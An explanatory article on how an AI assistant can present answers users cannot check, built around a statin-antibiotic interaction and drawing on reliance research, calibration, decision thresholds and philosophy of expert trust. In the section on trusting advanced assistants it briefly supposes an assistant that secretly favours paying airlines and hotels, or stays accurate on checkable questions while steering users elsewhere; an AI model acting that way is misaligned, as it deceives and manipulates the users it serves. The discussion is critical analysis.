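# How an AI assistant should present correct answers that the user cannot verify

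## What is the problem with a correct answer that the user cannot check?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about medicine, law, tax and engineering, often because they lack the training to work out the answer themselves. For the same reason, they often cannot judge the answer they get. Presenting a correct answer to such a person involves deciding how sure to sound, how much reasoning to show, which other sources to point to, and what to do if the person doubts the answer. Philosophers, psychologists and AI developers have each worked on some of these questions. They all face the difficulty that a way of writing that makes correct answers believable can make wrong answers believable too.

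### A question about two medicines

A patient takes simvastatin every evening to lower their cholesterol. A doctor who does not have the patient's full list of medicines prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection. The patient asks an assistant whether it is all right to take both.

The correct answer is no. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme the liver uses to clear simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood. *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work that put the rise in exposure at about tenfold. High levels of a statin raise the risk of muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle fibres that can injure the kidneys. Rhabdomyolysis is rare but can be fatal, according to *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, the Specialist Pharmacy Service's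 guidance for health staff in Britain's NHS. Under that guidance, a patient who has to take clarithromycin must stop simvastatin during the course and can usually restart it as soon as the course ends. The same patient could have kept taking simvastatin with azithromycin, a related antibiotic.

The patient cannot judge any of this. An assistant that wrongly warned against azithromycin "because it inhibits CYP3A4" would sound just as well informed, and the patient would need to know some pharmacology to recognize that azithromycin doesn't.

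Reading the research might not help either. Mesgarpour and colleagues examined Austrian insurance records covering 28,484 courses of clarithromycin, of which 2,317 overlapped with a statin. Patients whose statin depends on CYP3A4 were about twice as likely to die or be hospitalized within 30 days, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, diabetes, heart disease and other antibiotics. A Canadian study they discuss found roughly double the risk of hospital admission with rhabdomyolysis among older people on such a combination. Both results can be correct, because counting admissions for any cause can hide an increase in a rare muscle disorder, and the Austrian records don't show whether doctors had told patients to pause the statin. But a patient who read only the Austrian paper might well conclude that the assistant was wrong.

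The patient can look up the conclusion. The UK leaflet, emc's *Simvastatin 10mg, 20mg, 40mg and 80mg tablets*, lists clarithromycin by name under "Do not take Simvastatin". The US label, the FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, also rules out the combination. The wording varies a little between official sources. On the NHS's patient page, *Cautions with other medicines*, the advice is to tell a doctor or pharmacist, and the doctor may then lower the dose, change the statin or pause it. A pharmacist could resolve this quickly, but the patient would still have learned nothing about liver enzymes. The patient would be relying on the pharmacist's word as well as the assistant's, and would remain in what philosophers call epistemic dependence, which means believing something because someone better placed to judge it says so, without having the evidence oneself.

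Some questions are easier to check than this one, and others are harder. Someone who asks for the total interest on a loan could check the answer directly, with some effort, by redoing the sum in a spreadsheet. The patient with the two medicines can check only indirectly, by finding out whether people better placed to know give the same answer. Sometimes no check exists. Suppose a patient with a rare tumour asks which of two treatments would work better, when no trial has compared them and the specialists disagree. The patient will have one treatment and never learn how the other would have gone. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers, that most research on reliance assumes there is a known right answer to score the output against, but that with generative AI there often isn't one available. How hard an answer is to check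 also depends on the circumstances. The medicine question is harder to check at two in the morning, when the leaflet has been thrown away and the pharmacy is shut, than it was at noon.

### Four outcomes

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, shown here for the two medicines.

| | The patient accepts the answer | The patient rejects the answer |
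|---|---|---|
| The assistant correctly answers "no" | Stops simvastatin for the course: appropriate reliance | Takes both: underreliance |
| The assistant wrongly answers "yes" | Takes both: overreliance | Asks a pharmacist first: appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. In this case, either error leads to the patient swallowing both tablets.

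People can score well on these definitions in more than one way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will make mostly good decisions without ever having told a right answer from a wrong one. Ten of the experiments address this by having people answer on their own first. When the AI disagrees, the researchers check whether people switch if the AI is right and keep their own answer if it is wrong. This is a good test for a radiologist but a poor one for the patient, who starts with no answer or a guess.

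Luck also affects whether a decision counts as overreliance. Passi and colleagues cite an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI when it happens to be wrong, they have overrelied by the definition above, even though following it was clearly sensible. The four outcomes are best used to count errors over many answers. Whether a particular decision was reasonable depends on what the user could know at the time and what was at stake.

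### Why the conversation does not settle it

Users can usually tell very little from the text on the screen about whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key piece of information removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%, but the second figure is still high enough that the absence of a hedge was poor reassurance. The study is useful for showing how loosely the wording tracked the errors. Its error rates are no guide to how a leading assistant handles an ordinary medical question, because half the prompts were incomplete by design and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort.

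Readers do not make up for this by spotting errors in the content. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade answers from GPT-3, which is now a very old model, then showed some of the answers to laypeople without the grades. The laypeople judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid, and were about equally inclined to follow both.

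Users get little protection from accepting correct answers only somewhat more often than wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and users accept 95% of its correct answers and 87% of its wrong ones. They accept 76 correct answers and about 17 wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 18.6%. If they had accepted every answer without reading it, false trust would have been 20%.

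An assistant does not know which of its answers are wrong, so any rule for presenting correct answers will also apply to wrong ones. A confident opening, a worked explanation or a citation will accompany both. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a presentation helps people accept correct answers without also asking how it affects their acceptance of wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

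The most direct way for an assistant to help the user is to state its confidence, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, if it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, eighty should be correct. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

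An assistant can be calibrated without showing the user which answers to doubt. If it is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but every answer looks equally doubtful. A second assistant, also right 80 times in 100, might attach "98%" to fifty answers, of which 49 are correct, and "62%" to the other fifty, of which 31 are correct. It is calibrated too, but 19 of its 20 errors are in the "62%" group, so the user knows which answers to doubt more.

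Researchers often score discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The always-80% assistant scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second assistant scores 0.78. The unprompted hedging that Sadi and colleagues measured scored 0.56. Models may hold better information than their wording conveys. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the probabilities that four small models assigned to their own words as the confidence signal and found scores between 0.76 and 0.85 on trivia questions. The models and questions differed from those Sadi and colleagues studied, so the gap is only suggestive.

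Cacioli also warns that the usual calibration score can rank a less useful model higher. In his example, one model reports 90% every time and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when correct and 60% when wrong. The second has the worse calibration score but is much more useful, because its confidence helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. Users would still misjudge how likely its answers are to be right if they took its numbers literally. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers, but improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

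### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 80% is enough depends on what the user will do with the answer. Let B be the gain from acting on a correct answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with what would have happened had the user ignored the answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, acting on it brings on average

pB − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + L) > L, so the user should accept when

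p > L / (B + L).

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters. The figures below are invented, and each user would put in their own.

A home baker asks whether a dough can spend the night in the fridge. A correct answer saves the baker an early start, a gain of 3 units, and a wrong one wastes some flour, a loss of 1 unit. Following the answer is worthwhile on average if its chance of being correct is above 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The always-80% assistant easily exceeds this threshold.

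Now suppose the assistant tells the patient that simvastatin and clarithromycin are fine together. If that were correct, acting on it would save a phone call, worth 1 unit. If it is wrong, the patient risks muscle damage. The loss is the severity of that harm multiplied by its probability, which is small. According to the FDA label, about 0.08% of trial patients taking 40 mg of simvastatin a day developed muscle disease over a median of four years, though clarithromycin raises the risk. Suppose the patient would make 99 phone calls to avoid that risk, making the loss 99 units. The threshold is then 99/100, which an assistant that is right 98% of the time does not meet.

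The correct answer was a warning, however, and a warning turns the sum around. If the patient holds off the simvastatin and rings the pharmacist, a correct warning gains 99 and a mistaken one costs about 1, for the call and perhaps a missed tablet. The threshold drops to 1%. The same patient should heed a warning at 80% and distrust a reassurance at 98%. (A patient who took "no" as a reason to drop the antibiotic would face a much larger loss if the warning were mistaken, so it matters which medicine the answer tells them to stop.)

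This helps resolve a disagreement about which error is worse. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, argues that overreliance does more damage, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) holds that underreliance can be just as harmful. Both can be right, because the harm from rejecting a correct answer depends on what the user does instead. The health worker still provides standard care, but the patient who dismisses the warning takes both tablets.

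Whether discrimination helps the user also depends on the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer loses nine times what a correct one gains, so the user needs 90% confidence to accept an answer. The user rejects everything from the always-80% assistant and gains nothing. With the assistant that sorts its answers into "98%" and "62%", the user accepts the first fifty and comes out 40 units ahead (49 gained, 9 lost). If that assistant were overconfident and labelled the groups "99%" and "92%", it would discriminate just as well, but the user would accept all hundred answers and lose 100 units overall. The baker, who needs only 25%, would accept every answer in all three cases.

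Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use payoffs of this kind to separate accepting too many or too few answers from accepting the right number but the wrong ones. A count of errors does not distinguish these two faults. A user who accepted all hundred answers from the well-labelled assistant would finish 140 units below the best possible result, entirely from accepting too many, and needs a better idea of how reliable the assistant is. A user who accepted fifty at random would finish 90 units below it on average, entirely from choosing badly, and needs some way to tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

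The same arithmetic applies to a change in presentation. Suppose a more assured style raises acceptance of correct answers from 70% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 80%. Over a hundred answers, eighty of them correct, users would accept 16 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. The new style therefore helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. It would help the baker, but it would make things much worse for a patient who is told that two medicines are safe together. An experiment that showed people only correct answers would miss this harm and make the style look like a clear success.

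## When is it reasonable to believe an answer one cannot check?

A patient who wants to be 99% sure before taking two medicines together, but can't judge the pharmacology, has to base that confidence on what they know about whoever gave the answer. Philosophers have argued for about forty years over when such confidence is reasonable, mostly with human experts in mind.

### Trusting someone else's reasons

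In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) started from things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them.

Suppose a pharmacist has good reasons to think that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together, and a patient has good reasons to think that the pharmacist has them. Hardwig held that it is then rational for the patient to believe the drugs are dangerous together, even if the patient has not done the research, could not do or assess it, and might not understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and its members would be less rational the more the society knew, which Hardwig thought absurd.

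The patient's reasons, such as the pharmacist's years of training, are about the pharmacist and not the liver. Hardwig therefore denied that they are evidence for the claim itself. The case against the combination is no stronger after the patient learns that the pharmacist accepts that case, and a chain of people trusting one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He conceded that this depends on what "evidence" means. Many people would count a reliable pharmacist's word as evidence because it makes the claim more probable. Under either definition, the patient's reasons are only as good as the pharmacist's.

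Hardwig also argued that thinking for oneself can be the less rational choice. He wrote that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the problem. (The patient who reads only the Austrian study and decides that the warning was wrong shows why.) Laypeople can raise objections, but they have to let the expert judge them, and they may have to accept the expert's rejection of an objection that still seems good to them.

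As an exception, he allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who seems to be biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. When experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit that the choice has no rational basis.

It isn't obvious how to apply Hardwig's argument to an AI assistant. His experts earn deference through sustained inquiry, whereas a language model has learned largely from text about other people's inquiries. The user could instead look for evidence of how often the assistant is right, or trace its answer back to the people who did the research.

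### What a layperson can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it seem. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A user who has only one answer can use the same kinds of evidence to decide whether to believe it.

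A novice can seldom tell whether an expert's argument works, because most of its premises are esoteric, Goldman's term for statements that only an expert can judge. "Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4" is esoteric for the patient, while "the leaflet names clarithromycin" is exoteric, meaning that a layperson can judge it. The novice may still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman put much less weight on speed and polish, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses also have.

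An assistant's explanation corresponds to the expert's argument, and it is the easiest of the five to fake. Assistants can explain wrong answers fluently too, and usually no rival is present to object. Readers may still be impressed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links visible reasoning to people crediting a model with superior knowledge and deferring to it.

Credentials are harder to fake. A model's credentials are mainly its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law, and proposes agreed thresholds of competence in each field before wide deployment. But a developer can choose which scores to publish, and a score means little if the model saw the questions in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026),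 a study of AI forecasts, models gave near-certain predictions on some questions, a pattern consistent with the outcomes having leaked into their training data. A regulator can also revoke a pharmacist's licence after a serious mistake, but a model's later mistakes don't change its benchmark score.

A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. With an assistant, the concern is mainly the developer's interests. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays, when it actually favours airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential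 treatment. Every price and flight time it gives could be accurate, and the developer could hide the bias simply by not disclosing the payments.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Laypeople can judge a track record because some statements that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the repair worked. Someone who keeps getting such things right probably knows something the rest of us don't, especially if there were many possible answers. A run of correct yes/no answers is weaker evidence because they are easier to guess.

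Users can judge an assistant by how its past answers turned out when it helps them fix a dishwasher, but this works badly for questions about whether two medicines are safe together. A patient wrongly told that they are will usually come to no harm and may count the answer as a success. Developers and outside testers can do much better by giving the same model thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody could do with a family doctor. The user then has to trust the testers, and needs to know that they tested the current version of the model on the kind of question being asked, because a model with a high overall score could still do poorly on drug interactions.

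Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps a novice much. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, it won't reliably take people from doubt to a better justified judgement when experts conflict. Goldman claimed only that the situation was not hopeless. His list is probably more useful for judging an assistant than for judging rival witnesses in court, because a developer can measure a model's accuracy but a juror can't measure a witness's.

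### When agreement counts

Goldman warned against automatically trusting an answer more because two advisers agree on it. If a guru's thousand followers believe something only because the guru does, their agreement adds no support to it, and hearing a rumour four times does not make it more credible.

Take two advisers who are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and a user who starts with no idea of the answer. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right with probability

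0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%.

If the second adviser copies the first, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time. A user who sees them agree cannot tell whether the second adviser copied the answer or reached it independently.

Goldman gave a general test. Once the user has heard the first adviser say "yes", the second adviser's "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by

P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is correct) / P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is wrong).

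The first adviser's word makes the odds 4 to 1 that the answer is right. Agreement from an independent second adviser multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. Agreement from someone who always copies the first adviser leaves the odds at 4 to 1. So does agreement from someone who repeats the first adviser only 40% of the time, regardless of whether the first is right. The second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

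Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence through their choice of whom or what to follow. If ten good pharmacists each chose to rely on the same reference book, their choice is some evidence that the book is reliable. By Goldman's own formula, their choice would count as evidence if they were more likely to follow a reliable book than an unreliable one.

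Most pairs of advisers fall between full independence and copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two advisers have the same error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

If each adviser has an error rate of e = 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time and both are right 72% of the time. When they agree, they are right 0.72/0.84 ≈ 86% of the time, so the correlation removes more than half of the gain that an independent second adviser would provide.

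Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. (This is a little hard on voting, since a user would need to know beforehand which model was best.)

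Asking the same model again helps even less than asking a different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and found that errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

Choosing models from different developers may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models judging true and false claims, using signals read from inside the models. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36 by one method), but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by a second. The formula helps explain why. For the two 80% advisers, the same drop in correlation would raise the reliability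 of their agreement only from about 88% to 89%. Choosing a more accurate second model could easily help more than choosing a more different one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and an unforeseeable event makes everybody wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models tended to coincide more. This is perhaps more worrying, because although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may be less likely to expose the ones that remain.

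One plausible cause is shared training material. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data for similar purposes could come to weigh evidence in the same way. Asking a second model or a pharmacist is useful to the extent that they could catch a mistake the first model made.

### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the patient accepts that the assistant knows more about medicines, but remembers taking the same two tablets last year without trouble. Should that memory affect whether the patient believes the assistant?

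On the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view, once the patient has recognized an authority, its word should replace the patient's own reasons about the question. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she took the idea from Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis". Jennifer Lackey and others hold the total evidence view, which says that the authority's word should carry a lot of weight but be added to the person's other reasons.

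The main argument for replacing one's own judgement with the assistant's is based on track records. If an assistant is right on 90% of yes/no questions and a user is right on 60%, with independent errors, they will disagree on an average of 42 questions in every 100, and the assistant will be right on 36 of those. A user who always follows the assistant gets 90 right. One who follows their own judgement on 14 of the 42, without being able to tell where the assistant is more likely to be wrong, gains 2 correct answers and loses 12, which lowers their score to 80.

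But the user's own opinion contains some information. When the user and the assistant agree, the assistant is right 54 times out of 58, or 93%. When they disagree, it is right 36 times out of 42, or 86%. A user who weighed both opinions perfectly would still side with the assistant each time, but would be less sure when they disagreed. A user who simply replaced their own opinion with the assistant's would be 90% sure in both cases. If a decision needs 90% confidence, the first user would act after agreement and look for more information after disagreement.

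So the choice depends partly on how well people weigh their own reasons. Taking the tablets last year without trouble is weak evidence of safety, because the harm is rare, but it probably feels like strong evidence to the person who took them. Replacement protects users from that mistake, but it also discards the occasional good reason.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) favors addition over replacement when the authority is an AI. He argues that AI strengthens three existing objections to replacement. First, an authority may lack a relevant fact that the layperson has, and AI systems' impressive record may lead users to assume that the system has already considered everything. Second, people who trust a corrupt community can get stuck in it, and an automated system may shape what they see without their noticing. Third, people who give up their own reasons may get nothing in return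 if the system provides only a verdict.

The last objection is more convincing for an image classifier than for a chat assistant, which can offer reasons. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. Some assistants do hedge, but their unprompted hedges are a poor guide to errors. His first objection applies fully to chat assistants. The patient may know that they stopped taking simvastatin in March, but the assistant won't have that information unless somebody provides it.

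Under Lange's own proposal, a user defers by default to a system that has shown itself to be reliable, but withholds or reconsiders in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

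In practice this is fairly close to replacement. Lange accepts that full deference is especially appealing when a layperson has no relevant beliefs to begin with. Many people who ask an assistant about medicines are in that position. The larger difficulty is that users can't easily tell whether the first two situations apply. The patient doesn't know whether anyone has tested the assistant on drug interactions. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the conditions for such deference, and mentions medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation as among the closest.

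### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

All of this assumes that an AI system can have authority. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. In their view, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary from Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), AI systems on their own, including language models, can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

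Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a different objection, about accountability. She draws on a common distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because those colleagues are responsible for what they do. Depending on an instrument is also acceptable if someone understands it and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reached its result, and the system can't take responsibility. Koskinen considers treating a scientist and an AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole, but argues that this also conflicts with the accepted account of trust in science. The hybrid expert proposed by Ferrario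 and colleagues may well face the same difficulty.

Other philosophers define authority by what it does for people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Rico Hauswald's argument that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, since the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference all resemble those found with human authorities. Lange agrees, and adds that if a definition requires an authority to have beliefs, the apparent authority of AI is a reason to reject that definition.

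Boisseau (2026) argued against the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They consider Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

A patient can leave much of this unsettled. If an assistant were right about drug interactions 99.9% of the time, ignoring its warning because it lacked understanding would be as odd as ignoring a thermometer. But the objections do affect what the patient can infer from that accuracy. A pharmacist who understands why two drugs interact can probably handle an unusual case, whereas an assistant that does well on ordinary cases might not. A pharmacist also answers to a regulator, which gives the patient a reason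 to trust the advice without assessing it.

Manzini and colleagues address the second point by separating trust in competence, the belief that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do, from trust in alignment, the belief that its aims fit the user's interests. Both kinds of trust apply to the developer as well as the assistant. The holiday assistant could be perfectly competent and still fail on alignment, while a company with the best intentions may build an assistant that gets drug interactions wrong.

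A good track record is mostly evidence of competence. It is weaker evidence of good aims, because a developer who wanted to steer users could keep the assistant accurate on questions they can check and steer them on the others, where they are least likely to notice. Manzini and colleagues therefore look for evidence beyond the assistant's answers, in its design, the developer's practices, and outside regulation and oversight.

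### What the assistant would have to disclose

These positions differ on what the assistant should tell the patient. On Hardwig's account, the patient most needs to know where the chain of trust ends, so the assistant should say that the manufacturer's leaflet rules out the combination. The patient is then not relying on the assistant alone. Following Goldman's list, the assistant should give its measured accuracy on similar questions and say who measured it and who stands to gain from the answer. If the assistant says that several sources agree, it should also say whether they all took the claim from the same place.

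For a defender of replacement, the patient mainly needs the accuracy figure, to know that the assistant is more reliable than their own judgement on this kind of question. A long explanation might only tempt them to reopen the matter. On the addition view, the patient needs to see what went into the answer, so the assistant should say that it assumed the patient still takes simvastatin and that the advice would be different for azithromycin. Marchal and colleagues similarly propose that an AI agent should be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Under Lange's conditions, the assistant should also warn the patient when a question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.

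Koskinen's argument suggests that the assistant should name a person or organization that answers for the advice, or say plainly that there is none. For Ferrario and colleagues, it would matter whether a competent human had used the system and stood behind the result. Manzini and colleagues would also consider paid placements and other conflicts between the developer's interests and the user's.

The assistant can include some of this in its answer, such as its assumptions and the name of the leaflet, which the patient can check. It can also say that it is right 98% of the time or that nobody has paid for the recommendation, but the patient can't check those claims any more easily than the original answer. Those claims need backing from someone outside the conversation who has tested the model or examined the company, and whom the patient has some reason to believe.

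## How should the assistant say how confident it is?

Suppose outside testers have found that 98% of an assistant's answers about drug interactions are correct. The assistant still has to tell the patient this without being misunderstood. It could write "98%", "I'm almost certain" or "probably", or mark only the sentence it doubts. Climate scientists and statisticians faced the same choice long before AI developers did, and psychologists have tested how their readers reacted.

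### What readers make of "likely"

The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how laypeople understood such statements, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. This matters most to readers who need high confidence before they act. Someone who needs 90%, and takes "very likely" to mean about 70%, will ignore a finding that met their standard.

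Readers also differed a great deal from one another. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research. The numbers people gave for different words overlapped heavily, and some readers even put the words in the wrong order. Giving people the panel's table of definitions helped only slightly. When Budescu and colleagues instead printed the numbers in the sentence, next to the word, readers' estimates came closer to the panel's definitions, and readers told the terms apart better. Budescu (2016) later advised the panel to let its authors narrow the printed range when the data allowed it, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

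Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66–90% at EFSA, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. An assistant learns from text by people who use each of these scales and by many more who use none of them.

Many professionals, including doctors, still prefer words to numbers, according to *Verbal probabilities*, partly because a number can suggest more precision than they have. But when the wording is vague, readers interpret it using the context, such as how severe the harm would be. A patient asking about muscle damage could understand "probably safe" differently from a baker asking about dough.

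### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit they are unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

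In the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell a little with the verbal statement (0.21). On the BBC site, readers who saw a range around the unemployment rate thought the figure somewhat less certain (0.19), but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as before. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. However, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites earlier studies in which ranges suggested dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20% of participants, and honesty and competence to 25–49%.

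The experiments also showed that readers can notice that a number is uncertain without noticing how uncertain it is. Doubling or halving the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did replacing "somewhat" in "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot". When the text described a figure only as "estimated", readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

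These experiments suggest that an assistant can probably express uncertainty in numbers without losing much trust. But every figure in them was a genuine estimate, so nobody had to reject a wrong one. Ranges also suit questions about quantities. For a question like "Can I take both tablets?", the assistant would have to give the probability that its answer is right, which is a claim about itself.

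### How much of the model's confidence reaches the user?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The study used three models that are now old. It tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

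For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter of its chosen answer, compared with the other three letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". To measure users' confidence, they showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not its probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In all, 301 people took part, and each saw 40 questions.

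The researchers scored calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A score of 0.26 means confidence differed from accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. They scored discrimination with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, which varied the wording of the explanation.

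| Whose confidence | Calibration error (GPT-3.5, PaLM2, GPT-4o) | AUROC (GPT-3.5, PaLM2, GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.10, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.78 |
| Users who read the default explanation | 0.26, 0.29, 0.17 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.59 |
| Users who read wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15, 0.23, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.65, 0.69 |

With the default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, users were mostly overconfident. The researchers had picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Users might have been less overconfident with a more typical, easier set of questions.

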